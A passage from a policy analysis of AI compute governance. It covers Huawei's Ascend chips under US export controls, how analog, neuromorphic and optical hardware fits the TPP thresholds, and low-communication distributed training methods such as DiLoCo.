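Every Ascend chip in the table would be in class .a. If Nvidia made the 950DT, it would need a licence to send one to Shanghai. But Huawei designs the chip in China, a Chinese foundry makes the dies, and Chinese companies buy the chips, so nobody exports anything from the United States. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Their combined TPP would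 be 1.28 billion, over 100 times the 12,000,000 threshold in the November 2026 export rule. That threshold applies to data centres receiving controlled exports, so it doesn't apply to a site filled with Chinese chips.

The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C it replaces, which Epoch AI attributes to manufacturing. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, and a teardown found memory from Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, and it reduced the two processing dies from about 665 mm² each to about 400 mm². Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share of working dies is e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²). At 0.2 defects per cm², 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones.

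Memory limits Huawei's output more than processing dies do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half are 950PRs, which appear to use a slower and more plentiful type of memory. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use foreign HBM, partly stockpiled before the December 2024 controls and partly smuggled. Only about 240,000 chips use Chinese HBM, and the other 80,000 use smuggled stacks. All 1.5 million chips together amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia that year. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

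As with the H20, how well Huawei's 950DT substitutes for a B300 depends on whether the buyer wants to train models or run them. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, arithmetic costs 3.4 times as much on the 950DT, but memory bandwidth costs the same. The Straits Times reports that Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60%. If that increase applies to Epoch AI's figure, arithmetic costs 5.4 times as much on the 950DT and bandwidth 1.6 times as much.

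The price ratio does not reflect the drawbacks of Huawei's software. Leading laboratories have used Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, for many years, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and that the gaps vary between versions.

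### Models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese laboratories have found it easier to run finished models on domestic chips than to train new models on them. Epoch AI says DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia because it could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek and its peers still trained largely on Nvidia hardware but were serving more of their models on Chinese chips.

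But several laboratories have now completed large training runs. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of models that the state-owned operator China Telecom trained from start to finish on Ascend chips, with help from Huawei. The largest has 1.1 trillion parameters and used 8,192 devices. Before the main run, the engineers compared results between hardware platforms and found that the model's error diverged. They started with a tiny model on one device and enlarged it step by step until the fault reappeared, then traced it to a difference in how two software frameworks applied weight decay, a routine correction that keeps parameters small. Nvidia's customers rarely need such checks, because so many others have already used the same software.

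China Telecom adapted its next series of models more closely to the hardware. According to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the Ascend 910C is strong at multiplying matrices but relatively short of memory bandwidth and of capacity for simpler element-by-element operations, and the team chose the model's structure to suit. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026) reports that one model in the series was trained on a cluster of 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. At 40% of full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 45 days. Those operations would count toward the European threshold just as operations on Nvidia chips do, and the EU could enforce the resulting duties if the company offered the model in Europe.

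The largest known model trained on Chinese chips is LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that it has 1.6 trillion parameters, the same as DeepSeek's flagship. *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies the chips as Huawei's. Meituan's result shows that a determined company can train a competitive model without Nvidia chips, which was in doubt after DeepSeek's failure with R2.

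Other claims of independence cover only part of the process. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the team used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, needs far fewer operations than the original training run. The software company iFlytek, whose Spark-X2.6 model has 293 billion parameters, told Zhang (2026), in *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model*, that it had overcome a bottleneck in using domestic chips to train for long tasks, but the 10,000-chip cluster it described was for inference.

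Smaller laboratories have also trained models without Nvidia chips, though this took extra engineering work. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes an image and language model trained and served entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Its developers had to rebuild a central routine because the existing version ran only on the software used with graphics processors. Their tightest constraint was memory per chip. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 accelerators from Hygon, another Chinese designer.

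### How American law extends its reach

US export law applies to goods in the United States, American goods abroad, and foreign products with more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25%. A chip made in Taiwan may contain no American parts, but the foreign direct product rule can also cover it because of how it was made. The rule applies to a foreign product if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a direct product. Each version of the rule also sets a condition on the product and its destination or buyer.

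If a foundry in Taiwan uses an American etching machine to make a class .a chip for a customer in China, it needs an American licence to ship the chip, even though the chip has never been in the United States. A 2020 version of this rule, aimed at Huawei, ended TSMC's direct business with the company. The October 2022 controls included a version for advanced chips bound for China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended that version to many more countries that were under arms embargoes or raised national security or missile technology concerns, but not to close allies.

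TSMC obeys the rule because it would otherwise lose the American machines, software and customers it needs. SMIC also uses American equipment. In May 2025 the agency warned that using an Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D anywhere in the world risked a violation, since Huawei had probably relied on American technology to design or produce them. American law therefore already applies to Chinese chips made in China, but the penalties have little force against Huawei and SMIC, which were placed on the US trade blacklist in 2019 and 2020. They have more force against a bank or cloud company in a third country, so the warning matters for Huawei's efforts to sell in Malaysia and Egypt.

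Controls on chipmaking equipment affect the Chinese factories more directly. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with very short wavelengths of light and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government licensed a sale to a Chinese customer in 2018 but let the licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure, and ASML never shipped the machine. The United States restricted other advanced equipment in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. Without EUV machines, SMIC prints its finest patterns with older ones in several passes per layer, which slows production and creates more opportunities for defects. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest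 chips.

Compute controls depend on a concentrated supply chain. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments can track and control new AI chips because a small number of factories make almost all of them, and a handful of suppliers provide the lithography machines and memory. Tracking and control would be much harder if the industry were less concentrated. Barnett considers a sudden change unlikely, since new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

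### Foreign availability

Export lawyers say a controlled item has "foreign availability" when the restricted country can actually obtain a comparable item from outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Officials applied this test to computers in the 1990s, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repeats its premise that unilateral controls are generally less effective on items that are widely available abroad.

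The Ascend line passes this test on performance but fails it on quantity. For running models, the 950DT is comparable to an H100, with slightly more memory bandwidth and half the arithmetic throughput. The 960DT should match the H200's TPP and double its bandwidth. But Huawei's entire production for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's by computing power, and it falls short of Chinese demand. A finding of foreign availability based on data sheets would therefore be wrong for now, although the case for one will grow if Huawei's suppliers expand.

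### Whether controls speed up substitutes

Critics argue that the controls create the industry they are meant to hold back. In their view, export bans drive Chinese customers to domestic chipmakers, which gain the revenue and experience to make chips good and plentiful enough to render the bans useless. Without the bans, they argue, China would have depended on American chips for longer. Concern about foreign competitors dates from the start of the controls. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that Chinese and other foreign products would fill the gap left by the October 2022 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and would keep them as focused as possible.

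The claim about customers is largely right. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Xu told the company's 2025 conference that export controls had forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain. But some of the demand for Ascend chips comes from Chinese government policy and would exist without the controls. China began a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chip in 2018, before the United States had restricted either the company or AI chips. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after the United States had agreed to license it.

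There is also good evidence that customers help improve Huawei's chips. Huawei opened much of its software after DeepSeek's success brought in complaints and suggestions from users. It also gave the 950 more capacity for element-by-element operations, a known weakness of the 910C. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which scarce hardware pushes laboratories to optimize their work for Ascend, and what they learn improves Huawei's next chip. It thinks this cycle is at an early stage because Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

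However, extra demand cannot raise output while the factories and memory makers are already at their limit. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), and the 60% price rise is to be expected in such a market. The founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, according to Chi and Xu's *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (2026). The critics' argument therefore applies much better to a ban on chips alone than to one combined with controls on memory and chipmaking equipment.

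Whether the substitutes will defeat the controls depends on what the controls are for. The controls are working if the aim is to keep China's total computing power well below America's, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in performance per chip to grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold by 2027. The outlook is much worse if the aim is to prevent China from training models above some fixed level of danger. The 880,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei will make in 2026 are a small share of the world's computing power, but running together at full speed they could perform 10^26 FLOP, enough for a very large training run, in about 32 hours.

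The claim that China would otherwise have stayed dependent is the hardest to test because it concerns events that did not happen, but the January 2026 policy on the H200 allows a rough comparison. If a manufacturer sent 500,000 H200s to China under its volume limit, those chips could do 57% as much arithmetic as Huawei's 2026 output. They would add to China's computing power immediately. They would slow Huawei only if it lost sales to them, and it would lose few while it cannot fill its existing orders. Selling chips to keep China dependent therefore looks like a poor trade for the next two or three years.

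The balance could change around 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, up to about a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei also plans to start stacking layers of processing circuits, which would partly make up for SMIC's lower transistor density. By then lost sales would hurt Huawei more, and the United States would have less to withhold.

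## Analog, neuromorphic and optical hardware

TPP can rank any digital chip because every digital chip multiplies numbers of a known length at a known rate. Some experimental hardware computes in other ways. Analog chips multiply with electric currents, neuromorphic chips pass brief signals called spikes between artificial neurons, and optical chips compute with light. If developers could train large models cheaply on any of these, regulators could not apply the export formula or the training thresholds without an agreed way to convert the hardware's work into digital operations. In published results, this hardware has run already trained models of up to about 8 billion parameters but has trained only very small ones.

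### How each kind computes

The multiplications in a neural network combine a list of inputs with a grid of stored weights, which are the model's parameters. A digital chip fetches each weight from memory and multiplies it in a separate circuit. An analog in-memory array keeps the weights where they are, as the conductances of tiny memory cells at the crossings of a grid of wires. (Conductance is the inverse of resistance.) The chip applies a voltage to each row in proportion to an input. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that meet in a column add up:

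current in column j = sum over all rows i of (conductance of cell i,j × voltage on row i)

A converter then turns each column's current into a digital number. IBM builds such arrays from phase-change memory, whose resistance depends on how much of its material has crystallized. Several Chinese groups use resistive memory, in which voltage pulses form and break conducting paths. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the approach is attractive because it avoids the limited bandwidth between memory and processor, the same limit that made the H20's fast memory valuable.

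Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Each artificial neuron adds up the signals it receives and sends out a spike when the total passes a threshold. Idle neurons use little energy, so the chip is efficient when few of them are active. The two best-known designs are both digital. Intel's Loihi 2 has circuits built for spikes, while each SpiNNaker 2 chip, developed in Dresden, has 152 small Arm processors that can simulate neurons in software.

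An optical chip represents a number by the brightness or phase of a beam of light. One modulator scales the beam's brightness by an input and another scales it by a weight, so the brightness of the light that emerges is proportional to their product. A detector adds up the beams that reach it. Other designs pass light through a fixed pattern that makes it interfere with itself, which performs many multiplications in one pass. Light crosses the chip in well under a nanosecond. Beams of light barely affect each other, so most designs use electronics for the nonlinear steps between layers.

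### What counts as an operation

For an analog array, engineers count the operations that a digital chip would need for the same result. IBM's HERMES chip has 64 cores, each with a 256 × 256 grid. Each time a core applies its 256 voltages, IBM counts 65,536 multiplications and as many additions. A core can do this about every 130 nanoseconds, which gives 63.1 trillion operations a second for the chip. The count is reasonable, but the analog result doesn't quite match the digital one, because noise changes it slightly each time.

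Spikes are harder to convert. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons connects to 1,000 others. A conventional chip performs a million multiply-accumulate operations to pass signals through all the connections. If 5% of the neurons spike, a neuromorphic chip performs 50,000 additions and no multiplications, since a simple spike is either present or absent. But one round of spikes carries little information, and if the network needs 20 rounds to express the same values, it also performs a million additions. The export formula counts multiply-accumulates, so on a strict reading, a chip that performs only additions has a TPP of zero. Even a generous reading leaves out the main advantage of spiking hardware, because the formula disregards any gain from skipping zeros.

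Intel's own figures are less affected by this difficulty because Loihi 2 can also run ordinary neural networks. The company announced in 2024 that Hala Point, a cabinet with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, could perform 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. That is about 17 trillion per chip, or a TPP of 139. By that measure, 114 chips would match one H100.

An optical device's operation count can depend almost entirely on which digital calculation the analyst compares it with. A glass lens performs a Fourier transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine patterns. For an image of a million pixels, the direct calculation takes about 10^12 multiplications, whereas the fast algorithm that computers use takes about 2 × 10^7. The lens's calculated speed therefore differs by a factor of 50,000 depending on which method the analyst chooses. In 2023 a team at Tsinghua University reported 4.6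 quadrillion operations a second for ACCEL, a chip that combines optics with analog electronics, and attributed more than 99% of them to the optics. At 8 bits this would be a TPP of 36,800, more than twice the H100's, although the team tested the chip on tasks such as sorting pictures into three classes.

Training thresholds have the same gap. The laws set them in floating-point operations and, in California and New York, integer operations as well. Analog arrays compute by passing current through resistors, which is neither kind of operation. Regulators could count the equivalent digital operations, but the American statutes do not require them to, and a developer who trained a model on analog arrays could argue that most of the run does not count toward the threshold.

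### From an analog array to TPP

IBM's HERMES-Core, a single-core design that *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) cites, performs 1.59 trillion operations a second per square millimetre on a 14-nanometre process. A hypothetical 600 mm² chip filled with such cores would perform 954 trillion operations a second. Its bit length is harder to state. Inputs reach the array through an 8-bit converter, but a stored conductance has no bit length, and noise usually limits its precision to the equivalent of 3 or 4 bits. The table shows how much the choice of bit length matters.

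| Bit length | Possible basis | TPP | Performance density | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Number format that the software uses | 15,264 | 25.4 | .a |
| 8 | Input converter | 7,632 | 12.7 | .a |
| 4 | Stored weight, low noise | 3,816 | 6.4 | .a |
| 3 | Stored weight, more noise | 2,862 | 4.8 | .b |
| 2 | Cell with only four levels | 1,908 | 3.18 | None |

Depending on the bit length used, the same analog chip could rank with an H100 or escape control altogether. The legal text supports using 8 bits. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines bit length as that of the longest input to the multiplication, and speed as the highest figure the manufacturer claims. For chips that convert analog signals to digital ones, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online edition of the regulations, similarly specifies the nominal number of output bits, not the "effective" number that engineers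 use to allow for noise. Using 8 bits would also treat analog and digital chips alike, since a digital chip with 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights counts as an 8-bit chip.

These figures overstate the hardware's performance because they leave out the links and digital circuits that a working chip needs around its cores. The complete 64-core HERMES chip covers 144 mm² and has a TPP of only 505 at 8 bits, with a performance density of 3.5.

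The formula also assumes that halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed, which isn't true of some analog designs. If a chip represents each input by the length of a voltage pulse, an 8-bit number needs up to 256 time slots and a 4-bit number only 16. If the pulses took up all the computing time, the 4-bit mode would be 16 times as fast and have eight times the TPP. Converters take time too, so the real gain would be smaller, but a manufacturer could still raise or lower a chip's TPP considerably by choosing which modes to offer. Analog hardware can also produce results more precise than its individual cells. In 2025 a Peking University team solved 16 × 16 matrix equations to 24-bit precision with resistive cells that hold 3 bits each, by computing a rough answer and correcting it over several cycles. It is unclear whether the formula should count those as 3-bit or 24-bit operations.

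### What the hardware has run

The table lists some of the strongest recent demonstrations, all from 2025. They ran finished models or, in the optical cases, performed tasks with weights already set. IBM's NorthPole is a digital in-memory processor that uses neither spikes nor analog currents, but it is included because it descends from the company's earlier neuromorphic chip.

| Hardware | Task and size | Reported result |
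|---|---|---|
| IBM phase-change chip (analog) | ALBERT language model, 7.1 million stored weights, seven language tasks | Average accuracy 1.8% below the digital version |
| IBM NorthPole, 288 cards (digital in-memory) | Granite chat model, 8 billion parameters | 28 simultaneous users, 2.8 milliseconds per token, 30 kilowatts |
| Intel Loihi 2 (neuromorphic) | Language model without matrix multiplication, 370 million parameters | Up to 3 times the throughput and half the energy of transformer models on a small GPU, in preliminary results |
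| Lightmatter processor (optical) | Image classifier, BERT language model, Atari player | Close to digital accuracy, 78 watts of electricity plus 1.6 watts of light |
| Microsoft analog optical computer | Handwritten digits and clothing images, up to 4,096 weights | Worked on small tasks; the 100-fold energy saving is a projection |
| LightGen, Shanghai Jiao Tong University (optical) | Image generation, over 2 million optical neurons | More than 100 times the speed and energy efficiency of leading electronic chips, by the team's measure |

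Reports of large energy savings often leave out the electronics around the novel component. Lightmatter included them when it reported that its optical processor performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 0.8 trillion per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100 at its rated peak. The evidence for energy savings is stronger for analog memory. IBM's 2023 speech-recognition chip reached 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt, over four times the H100's 8-bit figure. However, a speech model with 45 million weights needed five chips' worth of memory, and its word error rate rose by about two percentage points.

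Larger language models have so far run on analog hardware mainly in simulation. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) tested Llama 3.1 8B on nine benchmarks. With analog noise, its average accuracy was about 40%. Training low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that correct the output of the large fixed ones, raised the average to 60%. IBM's *Analog Foundation Models* (2025) retrained whole models of 1 to 4 billion parameters to tolerate noise, which takes more compute, until they performed about as well as digital models with 4-bit weights. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) aims to remove the retraining step, which would make it much easier to move an existing model onto an analog chip.

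In September 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented SpikingBrain, two language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters that convert internal signals into spikes. The developers trained and ran them on several hundred graphics processors from the Chinese company MetaX, so the models are not evidence that neuromorphic hardware can train or run models of this kind. Their energy savings are estimates for chips that could exploit the spikes. The developers also started the 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and trained it on only about 150 billion more tokens. This extra training took roughly 7 × 10^21 FLOP, all of which counts under the existing laws.

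### Why large-scale training is out of reach

Training demands more of analog hardware than running a finished model does, because it repeatedly changes the weights by tiny amounts. If a cell has 16 distinguishable levels, the smallest change it can store is about a sixteenth of its range. An update of one ten-thousandth of the range would be lost, even though about 600 such updates should together move the cell one level. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) describes a method that collects small updates in digital memory until they add up to a full step. The method worked in simulations with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, but it trains only low-rank adapters and leaves the original weights fixed. Training a whole model this way would require a digital accumulator for every weight, which would remove much of the benefit of analog storage.

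Memory cells also wear out. A training run over 15 trillion tokens, in batches of 60 million tokens, updates the weights 250,000 times, while flash cells typically survive between 1,000 and 100,000 writes. *Physical Foundation Models* describes accurate programming and write endurance as long-standing problems, and proposes to avoid them by permanently fixing most or all of a model's weights in the chip. Such a chip might run that model very efficiently, but it couldn't be used to train another.

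Capacity is improving faster. The HERMES chip stores about 29,000 weights per square millimetre, so a model with 8 billion parameters would need 275,000 mm² of silicon, about as much as six of Cerebras's wafer-sized processors. *3D-NAND-CIM* reports a block that bonds flash memory to a layer of ordinary circuits and holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, the same model would need about 1,670 mm², or two of the largest ordinary dies, and a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of Meituan's LongCat-2.0, would need seven wafers. Flash is also poorly suited to training. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the work, with support from IBM and the memory maker Micron.

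Converting between analog and digital signals uses much of the energy that the arrays save. In Lightmatter's processor, the light accounts for 2% of the power. Attention, the step in language models that compares each token with earlier ones, is also hard to run on these arrays because it multiplies two sets of freshly computed numbers. An array with stored weights would need constant rewriting to do that, so designers usually leave attention to digital circuits.

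Analog chips are not interchangeable, because each has its own pattern of errors and its conductances drift. In IBM's ALBERT experiment, drift reduced accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, and recalibration cut the drop to under 1%. These differences are a problem for large training runs, which need thousands of chips to apply the same update to the same weights.

Training results on this hardware are modest. In late 2024 researchers trained a spiking network on SpiNNaker 2 to sort points in a yin-yang pattern into three groups, a standard toy problem. *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning* (2025) studied an image model on part of a dataset of small pictures. No one can currently train a frontier model on this hardware at any price, so the cost ratio for assessing robustness is undefined.

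### Whether "digital" excludes an analog chip

In the 12 August 2026 edition of the regulations, class 3A090.a still covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" whose TPP or density reaches the thresholds. But a note to the same entry includes "neural processors" and "in-memory processors" among the covered types and refers to a list of integrated circuits that names optical ones.

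The note does not settle whether analog chips are covered, because everything in it could refer to digital chips. NorthPole, for example, is an entirely digital in-memory processor. A related entry, 4A090, covers analog and hybrid computers only if they contain a chip that meets the limits in 3A090. An analog computer containing an H100 is therefore covered because of the H100, regardless of its analog parts. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *BIS Expands Export Controls on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, the agency applies 4A090 only to general-purpose computers. A machine built around a single fixed model might fall outside it for that reason alone.

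The definition of TPP offers a better argument for coverage, because it adds up performance "over all processing units on the integrated circuit" and does not repeat the word "digital". Almost every analog AI chip also has digital circuits for attention and other steps. The entry could therefore be read to cover any chip with at least one digital processing unit, with the analog arrays counting toward the chip's total. It could also be read to require that the digital units reach the threshold by themselves, in which case an exporter could ignore the arrays when calculating TPP.

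The first reading fits the rule's purpose better, so the rule probably covers a hybrid chip if its total is high enough. It probably does not cover a chip with no digital processing unit. The regulations do not make clear whether simple digital adders behind the converters count as a processing unit. An exporter can ask the agency for a classification, but in a criminal case an American court might well resolve the doubt in the defendant's favour. Deleting "digital" would remove the doubt with almost no downside, although officials would still need a convention for bit length.

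Older manufacturing processes create a further gap. SpiNNaker 2 uses planar transistors, as do many analog and optical chips, which gain less from the newest processes. The density formula divides by die area but excludes dies with planar transistors, so for these chips it divides by zero. If officials treat the density test as inapplicable, such a chip needs a TPP of 4,800 before any control applies, three times the lowest threshold for other chips. The exemption for chips not meant for data centres also helps the many analog products intended for cameras and phones.

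For now, the thresholds matter more than the wording. HERMES has a TPP of 505, Lightmatter's processor about 1,050 and Loihi 2 about 140. A NorthPole card has a TPP of about 1,600, but its performance density is only 2, so it falls below both classes. The foundry presumption is stricter for Chinese designers who want to use a foreign foundry, because it could apply to a 14-nanometre chip like HERMES whatever its TPP.

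### Entries that name a technology

Older parts of the control list name unusual hardware directly. Paragraph 3A001.a.9 once covered neural-network integrated circuits whatever their speed, but it is empty in the August 2026 edition. Read literally, the old wording would now cover the neural processor in an ordinary phone.

The entry for optical circuits is still in force. It covers chips designed for signal processing that have an internal laser, a light detector and waveguides (channels that guide light). It also has no speed threshold, but a designer can avoid it by moving the laser off the chip. Many do so anyway, because silicon emits light poorly. Class 3A001 also covers chips that convert analog signals and process the results, but only if a single 8-bit converter takes more than 1.3 billion samples a second. A HERMES-Core converter needs roughly 77 nanoseconds per 8-bit sample, or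 about 13 million samples a second. The threshold applies to each converter separately, so a chip with hundreds of slow converters running in parallel falls outside the entry.

Class 4A004 covers whole computers of three types, again at any speed, and British law defines them in the same words:

- "Systolic array computers" let the user control the flow of data down to individual logic gates. Engineers call Google's TPU a systolic array, but its users have no such control.
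- "Neural computers" imitate neurons, with hardware that can change the strength and number of connections "based on previous data". Hala Point fits this well because Loihi 2 can learn on the chip. An analog array with weights fixed after training fits poorly.
- "Optical computers" represent data with light and use directly coupled optical devices as their logic elements. A processor that returns to electronics after every multiplication probably does not qualify.

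Class 4A090 misses Hala Point because no single chip in it reaches the limits, even though the cabinet has a combined TPP of 160,000. Hala Point still needs a licence for China because 4A004 covers neural computers. Naming a technology gives designers no threshold to stay under and lets officials act before anyone knows how to measure the hardware. But the entry applies equally to a laboratory curiosity and a machine that could train a frontier model, and its definition still reflects an early idea of what the technology would look like. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added ".z" paragraphs that link 4A004 and several other older classes to the new AI thresholds. These paragraphs impose the stricter AI controls on a neural or optical computer only if it contains chips that meet the limits in 3A090, so the doubt about "digital" applies here too.

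Export control class 4A906 both names quantum computers and sets thresholds for them, based on the number of working quantum bits and the error rate of a basic operation. It covers a machine with 34 working quantum bits only if the error rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower, but it covers one with 2,000 at any error rate. Officials could write a similar scale for analog chips, based on the number of stored weights and their effective precision.

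### Measuring output on a standard task

Regulators want to know how quickly a system can do useful AI work, and component figures are a poor guide to this for unusual hardware. The 288-card NorthPole rack, for example, equals 29 H100s in arithmetic throughput, about 1,100 in memory bandwidth, and less than one in memory capacity.

The control list already contains a rule of this kind. Class 3A001.a.12 covers processors for the fast Fourier transform if they complete a transform of N points in less than (N × log2 N) ÷ 20,480 milliseconds. For 1,024 points, the limit is half a millisecond. The test does not depend on the number or precision of the operations the processor performs.

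An AI version could limit tokens per second for a specified model at a minimum accuracy. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, already takes a similar approach, with separate tests for training and inference (running models) and a minimum quality for results. The accuracy condition would solve the bit-length problem, because a chip too noisy to be useful would fail it. Separate tests would also keep a good inference chip from counting as a training chip.

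The benchmark result depends on software as well as hardware. In the simulations with Llama 3.1 8B, a rule covering only systems with an average accuracy of at least 55% would have excluded the analog system until the researchers trained adapters. A manufacturer could submit a chip with poor software, get a low score and leave its customers to improve the software. Officials would have to test with the best adaptation available and repeat the test as methods improve. A chip with one model permanently built in couldn't run the official test model, and a foundry can't benchmark a chip that it hasn't yet made. TPP avoids these problems because anyone can calculate it from a data sheet.

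Total processing performance (TPP) is still the better first test for digital chips. A benchmark makes more sense as a second test, for hardware whose operations have no agreed meaning. The rules would name the technology so that officials review such hardware, and officials would use the benchmark to decide whether it needs a licence. Testing would be manageable while there are few such chips, and the agency could start with those whose makers claim a high TPP at any plausible bit length.

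International limits would also need a way to convert this hardware's capacity into standard units. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Measured by arithmetic throughput, Hala Point would count as about 10 H100-equivalents and the NorthPole rack as 29, though neither can train a large model. The treaty would also restrict research that endangers verification, which could presumably include work on a practical way to train on analog hardware. That restriction would stop the substitute before anyone had to measure its capacity. But much of the same research aims to make phones and sensors use less power, and inspectors would have to tell the two purposes apart while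 the work was still in the laboratory.

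## Training spread across many sites, home computers or botnets

Rules that apply to a cluster or a data centre assume that a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place. New training methods weaken that assumption by letting separate groups of ordinary AI chips train one model together over the internet.

The effect on the rules depends on the kind of site. Linked large data centres can train frontier models, but governments can easily find the centres. Small professional sites have trained a respectable model with about a twentieth of the EU compute threshold, and a network of mostly home computers has reached about a four-hundredth of it. A botnet, a network of machines that criminals have infected and control remotely, would do worse for its size. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) complain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that people in policy debates often confuse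 training across several clusters with training on hardware supplied by a community of contributors.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In each step of training, the model processes a batch of text and the software calculates a gradient, which is a number for every parameter showing how to change it to reduce the error. To use many chips, developers give each group of chips a copy of the model and a share of the batch. The groups average their gradients before the next step so that their copies stay identical. Each group therefore sends and receives at least one number per parameter at every step, and a large run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

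If the model is too big for one chip, the chips within a group also split it and exchange intermediate results many times per step. This traffic needs the fastest links, such as the 900 GB/s connections on an H100. Most of the new methods keep this traffic within a site and reduce only the traffic between groups.

A household connection is far too slow for ordinary training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. One exchange of gradients would take about eight days, and the run's 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

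### Low-communication training

In low-communication training, each group works alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. The best-known version is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. All groups start a round with the same parameters, θ. Each group m trains on its own data for H steps and ends with slightly different parameters, θ_m. The groups then average their changes:

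Δ = average over all groups of (θ − θ_m)

A second optimizer updates θ, using Δ in place of a gradient and carrying over momentum from earlier rounds. Every group starts the next round from the updated θ. With H = 500, the groups exchange data 500 times less often.

In the main test, eight groups trained a model with 150 million parameters. DiLoCo reached a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same computation and number of steps. Ordinary training did better, at 14.72, when it used that computation for eight times as many steps, but it took eight times as long. Exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The models were tiny, however, and most of the tests started from a model already trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way.

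DiLoCo reduced the total traffic but still sent the whole model at once while the chips waited. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), the groups send a few layers at a time, keep training while the data travels, and shorten each number they send to 4 bits. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens, reached the same loss as with ordinary training while exchanging 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. Over a one gigabit per second (Gbit/s) link, the run would take about 9 hours instead of 1,097.

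These changes depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested overlapping training and sending without the layer-by-layer schedule, in two runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both runs became unstable and failed within about 900 steps.

The newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, no longer requires the groups to keep pace with one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that collects updates from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and continues if a group fails. A model with 5 billion parameters trained across eight groups averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. Groups with different generations of Google's TPUs could train together, so a developer can combine old and new chips in one run.

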